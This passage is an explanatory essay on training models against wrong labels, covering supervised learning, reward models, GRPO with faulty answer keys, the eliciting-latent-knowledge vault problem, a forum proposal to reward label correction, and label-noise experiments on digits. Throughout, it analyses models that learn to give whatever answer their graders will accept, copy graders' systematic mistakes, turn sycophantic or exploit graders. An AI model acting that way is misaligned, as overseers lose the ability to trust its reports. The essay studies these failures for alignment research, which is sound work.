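# Training models to contradict their labelers when the labels are wrong

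## Labels, labelers and the truth

Machine-learning models learn from labels, which are the answers, ratings or scores that come with training examples. The labeler may be a person, another model or a program. Labelers make mistakes, and researchers have studied for decades how to train models despite those mistakes. When a model disagreed with a label, the model used to be wrong nearly every time. But models are now as accurate as the people who label their data on some subjects, so the mistake may be in the label. Several research groups have tried to train models to give the right answer even when the label is wrong.

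*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, which are language models with access to tools such as web search and code, on 50 unpublished research calculations collected from specialists in theoretical physics. Each problem had an answer that was hard to guess, and only the agent's final answer counted. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 49 out of 50. The team had originally marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they went back to the experts, they found subtle mistakes in the experts' own solutions. After the experts corrected these mistakes, Astra's answers were right in all the disputed cases.

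Such mistakes are not rare in physics tests. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists re-examine answers that six benchmarks counted as wrong. The physicists attributed 194 of the 308 apparent errors to the benchmark (a wrong solution, or a question too vague to have one answer), 95 to the grading and 19 to the model. These are not error rates for physics questions in general, because for four of the six benchmarks the team looked only at questions that one strong model had failed on every attempt. Ansari, Sun and colleagues warn developers that optimizing a model against flawed material can reinforce wrong behavior and penalize correct reasoning.

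If a developer had trained a model on the physicists' original solutions, including the mistakes, what the model learned would have depended on how the developer used the labels in training.

### How labels enter training

The simplest method is supervised learning, which takes questions paired with answers and raises the probability that the model gives to each listed answer. Formally, it minimizes the average of −log p(y | x), where x is the question, y the label and p the model's probability. Nothing in this formula depends on whether the label is correct. If an expert's solution drops a factor of two, training makes that error more likely, along with the steps that led to it.

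Models do learn mistakes from their training data. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, cite earlier work on GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that learned to imitate programmers' bugs. In their own experiments, they trained larger models on solutions written by smaller, less reliable ones. The larger models became more accurate than the solutions they had learned from, but they copied some of the errors and were much less accurate than when trained on correct solutions.

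For many tasks nobody can write down a single right answer, so labelers see two responses and pick the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each response a score r that fits these choices. In the usual Bradley-Terry form, the probability that the labeler prefers response A to response B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Further training then pushes the chatbot towards high-scoring responses.

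When a chatbot is trained with a reward model, wrong labels harm it indirectly, because the reward model generalizes from the labelers' comparisons to responses that no labeler saw. According to *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a workshop abstract, reward models often give too much weight to length and to agreement with the user (the root of sycophancy) and too little to factual correctness, largely because the people making the comparisons lack knowledge or time, or are biased. Training a chatbot with such a reward model encourages long, agreeable responses.

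Deciding which comparisons are wrong is hard. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) describes an audit of HH-RLHF, a public set of human comparisons between chatbot responses, that flagged 450 of the 8,552 test pairs as suspicious. One AI arbitrator judged 191 of the human choices to be errors. At least two of three arbitrators agreed that 118 were errors, and all three agreed on only 38.

The third route is reinforcement learning against a grader. The model produces its own attempts, and a grader (a person, a reward model or an answer checker) gives each one a reward. For mathematics and code, the grader is often a program that compares the attempt with an answer key or runs tests. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) describes the calculation used by GRPO, a common algorithm. The model makes a group of attempts at one question.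 Each attempt's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average reward, and that difference is then divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a question whose answer key is wrong. Fourteen reach the true answer and get a reward of 0, while two make mistakes that lead to the key's answer and get a reward of 1. The average reward is 0.125. The two incorrect attempts each get an advantage of about +2.6, and the 14 correct ones about −0.4 each, so the model learns to give the wrong answer. If no attempt matches the key, all 16 get a reward of 0, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question.

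The answers in the physics example are numbers that are hard to guess, so a model would rarely match a wrong one by accident. Many of the faulty solutions might therefore have done little harm in reinforcement learning, while supervised training on them would have taught the mistakes directly. A wrong key is more dangerous when the model sometimes makes the same mistake. On one problem in the audit by Ansari and colleagues, three of four attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol included an extra minus sign taken from a published paper about a related but different quantity. If the key had contained the same error, the grader would have rewarded those attempts.

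Even when the answer key is correct, the reward can be wrong because the checker can fail. In one problem about the tension in a rope, the model answered P/(3√6) and the checker gave it zero because the key had the equivalent expression (√6/18)P. Software tests fail in a similar way. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of the 27.6% of a coding benchmark that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that reject working code. Zhu and Kang regard faulty checkers as engineering problems that can often be fixed, and wrong labels as harder to fix. They reviewed 600 human-labeled examples from a dataset that pairs English questions with database queries and was already notorious for errors, and had to correct 372 of them.

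### Three targets

All three routes push the model towards whatever earns approval. This is usually also the truth, which is why training works at all. But "the right answer" can mean what is true, what this labeler said, or what a better labeler would say, and these can differ even for a small piece of code.

Suppose a function should return the average of a sensor's last n readings, or of all the readings if there are fewer than n. If n is zero, it should return zero. The list of readings is never empty. The programmer has written one line that adds up the last n readings and divides by n.

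An ordinary reviewer tests the function on a long list with n = 3, gets the correct average and reports no bugs. A senior reviewer notices that n = 0 makes the program divide by zero and crash, and reports one bug. Neither reviewer notices a second bug, because it doesn't cause a crash. Given the readings 10 and 20 with n = 4, the function returns 30/4 = 7.5 instead of the correct average, 15.

The ordinary reviewer's label is "none", the senior reviewer's is "one", and the truth is "two". The senior reviewer's label is the reference label, meaning the better label that shows the ordinary one to be wrong. A developer who discovers that ordinary reviewers miss bugs might well reward the model for matching the senior reviewer instead. A model that knows about both bugs in this function would then have to mention only the first to earn full marks.

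Reference labels have the same standing in the physics tests. The experts' original solutions were the best available answers until somebody looked again.

### Random and systematic error

The harm from wrong labels depends less on how many there are than on whether a model can predict them. A random error is a labeling mistake that nobody could predict from the example, such as a slip of the finger. A systematic error, such as one made by the ordinary reviewer who never tries n = 0, recurs on a recognizable kind of example, so a model can learn to predict it.

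In supervised learning, the ideal learner minimizes the average of −log p(y | x) by giving each label the probability with which it occurs for that input. If 20% of the labels are wrong at random, the learner gives the true answer a probability of 80%, and its top answer is still correct. If the wrong 20% instead come from labelers marking every function that fails when n is zero as "no bugs", the learner gives that wrong answer a probability of 100% on those functions.

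The standard remedy for careless labeling is to ask several people and take the majority. With three labelers who each err 20% of the time on a yes-or-no question, independently of one another, the majority is wrong when exactly two err or when all three do:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.096 + 0.008 = 0.104

A majority vote among three labelers cuts the error from 20% to 10.4% if their mistakes are independent, and more labelers would cut it further. But if all three make their mistakes on the same examples, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, the same as each labeler alone.

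Most real cases fall in between. Suppose all three labelers share a blind spot that covers 10% of the examples, and each errs independently on one in nine of the rest, so each is again wrong on 20% overall. The majority is then wrong on about 13.1% of examples. Hiring more labelers lowers this towards 10% but never below it.

AI judges behave much more like labelers who share a blind spot than like independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their verdicts with the majority of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts k judges with average correlation φ into k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent ones, which here gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51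 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, against a predicted 99.99%. The human majority is itself a reference label, though, and may not always be better than the judges' verdict on the contested items. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth 3.51 independent ones, and that changing the model family, the prompt style or the training seed did not remove the shared errors.

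Systematic errors often come from a labeling rule. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, traced many wrong benchmark labels to mechanical labeling procedures. One benchmark pairs a correct answer, cut down to a terse form, with a detailed answer containing a deliberate flaw, and always labels the terse one as better. When the flaw is trivial and the missing detail matters, the label is wrong in the same way each time. Ye and colleagues likewise expect errors on complex writing tasks to be mostly systematic, because these errors come from faulty reasoning and social bias.

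Shared errors also tend to escape audits. In the physics test, the disputed solutions were noticed because Astra disagreed with them. If Astra had made the same mistake as the expert, their answers would have matched and nobody would have had a reason to check. Some of the experts had used AI tools to help solve their problems, which makes a shared mistake slightly more plausible.

### Truth-tracking or grader modelling

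If a training method gets a model to answer correctly on examples whose ordinary labels are wrong, the model may have learned to track the truth, or it may have learned to better predict when its graders err. A truth-tracking model gives its best estimate of what is true, whatever the grader would say, while a grader-modelling model gives the answer it expects the grader to accept. Training can produce a grader-modelling model that has no deliberate plan to please anyone, simply by favoring whatever predicts approval.

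The code reviews show why test scores often cannot settle this. Let the senior reviewer's labels decide the reward, and consider three functions:

| Function | Bugs in the code | Ordinary reviewer's label | Senior reviewer's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a bug that any reviewer would catch | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Has a bug that only the senior reviewer catches | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Averages the last n readings | 2 | 0 | 1 |

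The second function reveals when a model has only learned to copy ordinary reviewers. Land and Bikel found something similar in one reward model, which agreed with detected wrong labels 78% of the time, versus 38% for comparable models. They suspect that the model was trained on the benchmark data or that its developers tuned it too closely to the benchmark.

But on that second function, tracking the truth and modelling the senior reviewer lead to the same answer and the same reward. They differ only on the third function, where the reference label is also wrong.

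Even there, the kind of error matters. If the senior reviewer had mistyped the count, a model predicting the label could not have foreseen the typo, and its best guess at the label would still have been the true count. Astra's success against the experts' faulty solutions is weak evidence for the same reason. If the mistakes were one-off slips, a model that only predicted the answer key would also have done best to calculate correctly. Stronger evidence comes from examples where the reference label is wrong in a way the model has had the chance to learn. To build such a test, experimenters need to know more than the grader does. For instance, they can train the model against a deliberately flawed reference and keep the correct answers to themselves.

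## A proposal to pay a model for correcting its labelers

The most direct way to get a model to contradict wrong labels is to reward it for doing so. In early 2022 a forum user called Redbird proposed a scale of rewards: a small reward for agreeing with a right label, a larger one for correcting a wrong label, and a huge penalty for agreeing with a wrong label or contradicting a right one. Redbird offered no experiment, but the proposal is simple enough to analyze on paper, and most of the analysis applies to any reward that relies on a better labeler to decide when an ordinary one is wrong.

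### The diamond and the camera

Redbird was trying to solve a problem posed by the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make advanced AI systems safe. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a vault that holds a diamond. An AI system runs the vault's defenses and chooses between sequences of actions that are often too complicated for a person to follow. It uses a model, the "predictor", to forecast what the vault's camera will show after each sequence. People judge which forecast videos look good, and the system searches for actions that lead to such videos.

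After some of those actions, the camera still shows a diamond even though the real one is no longer in the vault. A thief might put a picture in front of the lens, or swap the diamond for a fake. To predict the video correctly, the predictor must in some sense have computed that this will happen. This knowledge is "latent" because it is somewhere in the predictor's calculations but not in the video that people see.

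The obvious remedy is for developers to add a second output to the predictor, called the reporter, which can draw on the predictor's calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They train the reporter on break-ins simple enough for people to label confidently, and hope it will also answer honestly about complicated ones.

Two different reporters would score perfectly in this training. A "direct translator" is truth-tracking and puts what the predictor has inferred about the vault into human terms. A "human simulator" is grader-modelling and answers with what a person watching the predicted video would believe. If a thief walks out with the diamond in full view, both answer that it is gone. If the thief has covered the lens with a picture, the direct translator still answers that the diamond is gone, but the human simulator answers that it is safe.

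The same ambiguity arises outside the vault example. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* gives the example of a chatbot trained on questions about everyday life. The labels mark "seven years of bad luck" as the wrong answer to what happens when you break a mirror, and "a severe electric shock" as the right answer to what happens when you stick a fork in a socket. A model could fit these labels by telling the truth, or by giving whatever answer would get the most votes on Quora, a question-and-answer site.

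Labeling mistakes make the problem worse because the human simulator reproduces them and the direct translator does not, so training favors the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues mostly assume that the training labels are right. Redbird proposed adding wrong labels on purpose.

### Redbird's rewards

The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge") offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a training method that would produce an honest reporter and survive all the counterexamples the Center had listed. In the contest's forum thread, Redbird first suggested training the reporter with a weak evaluator, H1, who is easy to fool. If the reporter learns to simulate H1, the developers punish it severely and move on to a slightly stronger evaluator, H2, and so on up to H100, who judges as well as a human.

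When questioned, Redbird gave a more exact version with only two evaluators. For each training example, the developers have H1's label and H100's label for whether the diamond is in the room. They assume that H100 is always right, and pick the examples so that H1 is wrong on about 10% of them. The model sees the video, the actions and H1's label, but never H100's. It then gives its own answer and earns the following reward:

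| | H1's label is right | H1's label is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model agrees with H1 | 1 | −1000 |
| Model contradicts H1 | −1000 | 10 |

H1's label is the ordinary label here, and H100's is the reference label. The model earns ten times as much reward for correcting a wrong label as for agreeing with a right one.

How sure should a model be that a label is wrong before it contradicts it? Call the four payments a (agree with a right label), b (contradict a wrong one), c (agree with a wrong one) and d (contradict a right one), and let p be the probability that the label is wrong, given everything the model has seen. Contradicting earns pb + (1 − p)d on average, and agreeing earns pc + (1 − p)a. Contradicting is therefore better when p(b − c) > (1 − p)(a − d), which rearranges to

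p > (a − d) / ((a − d) + (b − c))

With Redbird's numbers, a − d is 1001 and b − c is 1010, so the threshold is 1001/2011, or about 0.498. If the reward for correcting a wrong label were only 1, the threshold would be exactly 0.5. The bonus barely changes the threshold because it is so much smaller than the penalties. A developer who kept the penalties would have to raise the bonus from 10 to 1002 to make the model contradict a label that it thinks has a one-in-three chance of being wrong.

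Dropping the penalties instead makes the bonus so strong that it causes overcorrection. With c and d at zero, the threshold falls to 1/11, or about 9.1%. Since 10% of H1's labels are wrong, a model that knows nothing about vaults and cannot tell good labels from bad does best by contradicting every label. It earns 0.1 × 10 = 1.0 per question on average, against 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for always agreeing. Under Redbird's full table, the same model would lose an average of 899 per question by always contradicting and 99.1 by always agreeing, so it would agree.

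The choice of training algorithm can cancel the bonus. In GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method described earlier, all the attempts in a group share the same label, so only two rewards are possible: 1 and −1000 if H1 was right, or 10 and −1000 if H1 was wrong. GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation, which removes the difference between the two cases. If 12 of 16 attempts are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of about +0.58 and each incorrect one about −1.73, whether the reward for a correct attempt was 1 or 10.

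The table also works only for questions with two possible answers. With more than two, a model could get a reward of 10 for replacing H1's wrong answer with a different wrong answer. The natural fix is to reward only answers that match the reference label, H100's answer. Redbird's table already does this on yes-or-no questions, because a model that agrees with H1 when H1 is right and contradicts H1 when H1 is wrong always gives H100's answer.

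### Why an imitator earns as much

That observation leads to the main objection, which goes step by step as follows.

1. The developers cannot see into the vault. When they call H1's label wrong, they mean that H100 disagrees with it.
2. The model therefore earns 1 or 10 whenever its answer matches H100's, and −1000 whenever it doesn't. The diamond's real whereabouts affect the reward only through what H100 believes.
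3. A model that predicts H100 perfectly always matches. It earns 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 per question on average, and no other behavior can earn more.
4. If H100 is right about every training example, a model that always tells the truth also earns 1.9, so the reward gives training no reason to prefer it.
5. If H100 makes mistakes that a model can learn to predict, the imitator still earns 1.9, while the truth-telling model takes a penalty of 1,000 for each of H100's mistakes.

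Even a few reference errors greatly reduce what a truthful model earns. Suppose H100 is wrong on 1% of the examples, spread evenly over those where H1 is right and those where H1 is wrong by H100's standard. The truth-telling model earns 0.99 × 1.9 − 0.01 × 1000, or about −8.1 per question, which is 10 less than the imitator. Without the penalties it would earn 1.881, only 0.019 less than the imitator. The penalties that stop an ignorant model from contradicting everyone therefore also make this gap more than 500 times larger. A reference error rate of 0.19% is enough to reduce a perfectly truthful model's average earnings to zero.

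This gap appears only if H100's mistakes are systematic. With purely random ones, the imitator would also earn about −8.1.

Christiano and colleagues had already met the same difficulty with a different kind of reference labeler. They considered having a trusted person operate the vault and try to fool the people watching. The operator, who knows the plan, then supplies the labels. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer happens to check for flaws 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates the observer gets the answer wrong and loses reward, as Redbird would want.

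But better labels could instead lead the reporter to simulate a more thorough human observer, one who checks for all hundred flaws. This reporter would give the operator's answer every time without ever reporting the information the predictor holds. It would fail only later, when the vault's AI system exploits something that no person would think to check, such as an unfamiliar physical effect in the camera's transistors.

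When the reference labeler is perfect on the training examples, what the model learns depends on whether honest answering or imitation is easier to learn, and it is far from obvious that imitation is easier. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* compares the two for an AI system that reasons by logical deduction from a model of the world. To answer honestly, the system needs a complete translation from its internal statements into ordinary language. To imitate a person, it can look up its own deductions about what that person would say, without having to understand the question. Imitation therefore looks simpler, but a world model that includes people must already contain a great deal about language, and an honest system could reuse that information, which might cancel the advantage. However, if the system's model of a person includes that person's biases, the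 simplest way to reuse the person's understanding of language may be to copy the biases too.

### Imitating a labeler the model never sees

In response to the objection, Redbird agreed that an H100 simulator would earn perfect reward, but questioned how the model could learn to simulate H100 without ever seeing H100's labels.

The first reply in the thread was that models often learn things nobody explicitly showed them. A direct translator would have to learn this way too, because developers cannot show the model how to translate its internal calculations into human concepts. If training can teach a model to translate without examples of translation, Redbird could not simply assume that training would fail to teach it to predict H100.

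A more basic problem is that leaving H100's label out of the model's input does not keep it out of training. On a yes-or-no question, the model gets a reward if its answer matches H100's and a penalty if it doesn't, so each graded attempt reveals H100's label. Over many examples, training can fit the model to H100's habits, including its mistakes, just as it fits the model to anything else that predicts reward.

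Redbird recognized part of this. The model might notice that all the training examples were easy and infer what kind of reasoner had labeled them. Adding hard examples would prevent that inference, but H100 would label some of them incorrectly. The developers could then penalize the model only where they were sure of H100's label, but the missing penalties would also be a clue to what H100 could and couldn't judge.

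Another commenter returned to Redbird's first version, with its long sequence of evaluators. Suppose the developers train a model to match H1, and then punish it for failing to match H2. The commenter thought the model would most likely learn to imitate H2, and then H3 when the target moved again. After a few rounds it might start to jump ahead, from H2 to something like H5 and then to H10. If H100 is always right, imitating H100 would satisfy every evaluator in the sequence just as telling the truth would, and by assumption imitating H100 was easier to learn.

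The contest drew several proposals of this kind, and the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* raises a similar objection to all of them. Training on evaluators 1 to N may produce a simulator of some evaluator M, stronger than any in the training data, instead of a direct translator. Such a model could be more accurate than every labeler it learned from and still miss whatever M would miss. Developers could try to prevent this by attaching each evaluator's number to its labels and requiring the model to reproduce the weaker evaluators' mistakes. But the model would then probably learn how judgments vary with the number, and nobody could say what it would do when given a number higher than any real evaluator's.

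### Keeping the model guessing

The model may learn to predict H100, so the developers might be able to help by making H100 harder to predict. Redbird suggested three ways to do this but conceded that none was guaranteed to work in the worst case.

The simplest is to misgrade some answers at random. Suppose the developers swap the reward and the penalty on 5% of the training examples. When H1's label is right by H100's standard, a model that gives H100's answer earns 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 1000, or about −49 on average. A model that gives the opposite answer earns about −950. Matching H100 is still by far the best policy, including on the examples where H100 is wrong. The noise might help if one of H100's mistakes were so rare that the false penalties obscured it, but it would also make rare truths harder to learn.

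Redbird's next idea was to reward the model on each example for matching a randomly chosen evaluator. The model isn't told which evaluator was chosen, so it does best by giving the answer that most of them would give. This is an improvement when the evaluators err independently. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023) lists it as one of the ways an imitator can outdo the people it imitates, because their answers vary and the imitator can consistently give the average one.

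But Redbird's evaluators differ in strength, and choosing among them at random lowers the standard. Suppose only evaluators 61 to 100 would notice a certain camera trick. If the developers choose evenly from all 100, the trick will fool the chosen evaluator 60% of the time, so the model earns more by reporting that the diamond is safe, even though H100 alone would have rewarded it for telling the truth.

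The most elaborate suggestion replaces H100 with a committee drawn from 100 experts, each with a different kind of expertise. On each example, the model has to match a random 50 of them. About 10²⁹ committees are possible, far too many to simulate one by one, and Redbird hoped to prove that a model would be extremely unlikely to learn to simulate the full panel of 100.

A model only needs to predict the usual verdict, though, not simulate each committee. How hard that is depends on how the committee reaches its verdict. If it votes, and 60 of the 100 experts share a mistake, about 97% of the possible committees have a majority that makes it. If 76 share it, every committee does, because the other 24 experts can fill at most 24 of the 50 seats. Drawing labelers at random therefore doesn't remove the earlier problem of a shared blind spot.

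Committees do better if the members pool their knowledge, so that one expert who spots a trick can convince the rest. If three of the 100 experts would spot a trick, it gets past only about 12% of committees. If just one would, that expert sits on half of the committees, and Redbird's bonus makes a difference. A model that knows H1 has fallen for the trick then faces a 50% chance that the committee will call H1's label wrong, just above the 49.8% threshold. It loses 495 on average by contradicting the label and 499.5 by agreeing. If none of the 100 experts would spot the trick, no committee will catch it.

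Redbird had more confidence in a separate proposal, "Withhold Material Information". The reporter would get a blurred or partial view of the vault while the labelers got a sharp and complete one, so the reporter would lack the information it needs to simulate them. An objection in the prize results to hiding parts of the input at random seems to apply here too. A simulator that cannot see what the labelers saw can still give the answer they most likely gave, based on what it does know. That answer is usually true when the labelers' full view is accurate, but if a fake diamond looks real even on the sharp camera, the most likely label is still "safe".

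All of these repairs change how well a model can predict the reference labels, but the reward still depends only on those labels. The Alignment Research Center had warned entrants that it suspected better data alone could not solve the problem, and that developers would have to reward or penalize something about the model's internal structure as well as its answers. Unsupervised elicitation methods use no trusted labels, so the model has no reference labeler to predict, but these methods need some other way to identify the truth.

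### Working out what the evaluator believed

The opposite approach is to model the evaluator explicitly and correct for their mistakes. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) gives the example of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes gave it credit when the hand was only in front of the ball. An ordinary learning algorithm treats this as approval of holding the hand there. But developers who know that the evaluators believed they were watching a grasp can attribute the approval to grasping instead.

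To make this exact, Lang and Forré describe each behavior by a list of features and assume the evaluator gives each feature a fixed value. A behavior's true worth is the total value of the features it actually has, while the evaluator's rating is the total value of the features the evaluator believes it has. If the developers know both the actual and the believed features, the ratings give a set of linear equations in the unknown values.

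One example in the proposal is a code reviewer who cares about security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. The reviewer rates four pieces of code and misses a vulnerability in one of them. Because the reviewer believes that none of the four has a vulnerability, we can't tell from the ratings whether the reviewer likes or dislikes vulnerabilities, let alone how much.

Now suppose there is a fifth piece of code, which is valid and has a vulnerability that the reviewer notices. For illustration, say the reviewer rates this piece −2 and rates the piece with the missed vulnerability, which looked merely valid, +3. To the reviewer, the two pieces differ only in the vulnerability, so its value must be −5. The developers can then correct the training score of the piece with the missed vulnerability from +3 to −2, even though the reviewer is still wrong about it.

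Lang and Forré prove in general that the ratings determine the true worth of every behavior if the evaluator's beliefs about the sample cover enough different combinations of features. They also describe exactly what remains uncertain when the beliefs cover too few.

This would be a real solution for a model rewarded on H100's labels, because it separates what the evaluator wants from what the evaluator mistakenly believes. But to correct the score, the developers had to know that the code contained a vulnerability and that the reviewer had missed it. In the vault case, they lack that knowledge because they are still trying to find out whether the diamond is there. Lang and Forré show that a looser model of the evaluator's beliefs can be enough when the exact beliefs are unknown, provided the model is rich enough to represent them. They suggest building it from large pretrained AI models,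 but this proposal is preliminary and would leave developers relying on an AI system for an accurate account of what happened.

### What a worst-case argument can establish

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned the informal arguments about the vault into theorems. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the system considers most probable. An "evaluation simulator" gives the answer the evaluator considers most probable. The theorems are about "robustly capable" systems, which choose the reward-maximizing behavior however the environment changes.

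Their first result is that if evaluators make learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable system is an evaluation simulator. Their second covers evaluators who make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. In that case, if the training method doesn't favor some robustly capable systems over others, it may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest system. Redbird's table gives the highest reward for H100's answer on every question, so the first result applies if H100 has learnable errors, and the second if H100 makes no mistakes on the training examples.

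The word "every" in the first theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because capability here means earning the most reward. A system that knew the truth, reported it and accepted the penalties would not count as robustly capable. The theorem therefore establishes which behavior earns the most reward, but not how close a real training run gets to that maximum. The second theorem establishes only that training "may" lead to the dishonest result. Real training methods favor some solutions over others, such as those that are easier to learn, and the theorem gives no probability that they will lead to the dishonest one.

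The contest used a similar standard. A strategy failed if the judges could describe one consistent situation, however unlikely, in which it would produce a reporter that gave a plainly wrong answer despite knowing better. The first reply to Redbird compared this to drawing reporters at random from a giant barrel and keeping the first one that performs perfectly in training. If that reporter happens to be an H100 simulator, the strategy has failed. The reply acknowledged that real training does not work this way, but under the rules Redbird had to show that training would never find such a reporter.

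Nearly all proposals fail this standard. The Alignment Research Center received 197 and gave 32 of them prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. To win, an entry only had to require a new counterexample, and the Center later described counterexamples to families that covered about 90% of the submissions. *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, a post that encouraged people to enter, calls the vault a "contrived hypothetical situation", and the Center said that such situations "may or may not come up in practice". It insisted on the worst case because a method that works on today's systems could stop working soon after AI systems learn to outsmart people, perhaps with little warning.

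The tie between the truth-telling model and the imitator rules out a guarantee of honesty, but it is only weak evidence of danger in ordinary training. Even Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible at first sight that a reporter trained on easy cases would answer hard ones honestly, because the predictor already represents what is happening and translating that representation may be the most natural way to answer.

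The argument from reference errors is more worrying because it doesn't depend on an unlucky draw. Whenever the reference labeler makes a mistake that a model can learn, the reward favors repeating that mistake. How much this matters depends on how often the mistake recurs and how hard it is to learn. A model may never pick up a mistake that affects three training examples out of a million. But reference labelers who consistently prefer long answers, or who all miss the same kind of bug, provide thousands of examples to learn from, and trained models sometimes learn to exploit their graders.

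## Learning digits from mostly wrong labels

Neural networks can learn the right answers from mostly wrong labels if the mistakes don't agree with one another. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues trained networks to read handwritten digits with up to 100 random labels for every correct one. One network still read 91% of new digits correctly. It was trained with ordinary supervised learning, without the bonus for contradicting labels that Redbird's proposal would have given it.

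### A hundred random labels for each correct one

Rolnick and colleagues used MNIST, a public collection of small pictures of digits, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. They included each training image once with the right digit and then up to 100 more times with a digit drawn at random from all ten. This kept every correct label, whereas most experiments of this kind corrupt some of the labels and so leave fewer correct ones. The test images had only correct labels.

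A label drawn at random from ten digits is correct one time in ten. At the highest dilution, an image of a three therefore appears with the label "3" about 11 times and with every other digit about 10 times, so roughly 89% of the labels are wrong. The 91% accuracy came from a four-layer convolutional network, a type designed for images. A perceptron, the simplest kind of network, reached 40%, compared with 10% for guessing. Results on harder images were similar. With 10 random labels for each correct one, a large network sorted CIFAR-10 photographs into ten categories with 85% accuracy.

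Real labelers make some mistakes more often than others, so the team also tested uneven errors. They kept 20 noisy labels for each correct one but made certain wrong digits more common. In one version, they favored the digits that a network most easily confuses with the right one. In another they favored the least confusable digits, and in a third they chose at random. The team then increased the bias until the most common wrong digit was as common as the right one. Accuracy stayed close to its level under even noise until the wrong digit was almost as common as the right one, and the choice of favored digits made little difference.

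### Why the truth wins the vote

On any single image, the right digit has one more label than each other digit on average, and chance usually erases that lead. But the training set has about 6,000 images of a three, which together have about 66,000 labels of "3" and 60,000 of each other digit. Chance shifts totals of that size by only a few hundred, so it won't erase a lead of 6,000. A network that treats similar images alike, rather than learning each one separately, will end up favoring "3".

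This is also why the method needs so much data. With 10 random labels per correct one, the network needed about 2,000 correct labels to reach 90% accuracy, and with 50 it needed about 10,000. Larger batches also helped, because each training step averages the adjustments from a batch of examples, and the adjustments from random labels roughly cancel out.

Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved a general version in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*. If wrong labels are spread evenly across K categories and make up less than (K − 1)/K of all labels, suitable networks approach the best possible accuracy as the data grow. For ten digits that limit is 90%, just above the 89% of labels that were wrong in the most diluted training set.

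Drory, Avidan and colleagues (2018), in *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN*, looked at the probabilities such a network assigns to each category. When they replaced 30% of the labels with random ones, the network gave the true category a probability of about 73% and each of the other nine about 3%, almost exactly the proportions in the training labels. Like the ideal learner described earlier, the network had learned to predict its labelers' answers, including their mistakes. It scored well because their most common answer was correct.

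### When the wrong label wins

Drory and colleagues also tested what happens when that condition fails. They paired each category with one wrong label and substituted it for the right one more and more often. The networks stayed accurate until the wrong label appeared about half the time. Beyond that point, they learned the wrong label instead of the right one.

A wrong label can be the most common one within a group of similar images even when the right label is more common overall. Drory and colleagues sorted each digit's images into clusters that looked alike, picked one cluster, and gave every image in it the same wrong label. Accuracy fell to about 80% when 20% of the labels were wrong in this way, but stayed near 100% when 20% were wrong at random. They compare the first case to an annotator who marks every poodle as a cat, so that the network learns to call poodles cats but gets everything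 else right.

A training set with 89% of its labels wrong can therefore produce a better digit reader than one with 20% wrong.

### Correcting for known error rates

If developers know how often labelers make each kind of mistake, they can correct for it. The usual tool is a noise transition matrix, which lists the probability of each label given the true category. Suppose labelers sort email and miss 20% of the spam, while marking 10% of legitimate messages as spam:

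| | Labeled "spam" | Labeled "legitimate" |
|---|---|---|
| Really spam | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Really legitimate | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Take a kind of message that really is spam 90% of the time. The labelers will call it spam at a rate of

0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.73

The observed rate would be 0.10 if none of the messages were spam and 0.80 if all of them were. The observed 0.73 is (0.73 − 0.10) / 0.70 = 0.90 of the way from 0.10 to 0.80, so the true rate is 0.90.

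Forward correction builds this into training. In *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016) have the network estimate the probability that a message is really spam, then multiply its estimates by the matrix to get the probability that a labeler would call it spam. They compare only this second probability with the labels. The network fits the labels best when the second probability is 0.73, which requires the first to be 0.90. Because the matrix models the labelers, the network doesn't have to imitate them, and after training the developers remove the matrix and use the network's own estimate.

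In 2013, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, had corrected the loss instead, meaning the penalty that training tries to minimize. Let L(spam) and L(legit) be the ordinary penalties for a given prediction under each label. With the error rates above, the corrected penalties are:

- when the label is "spam": (0.9 × L(spam) − 0.2 × L(legit)) / 0.7
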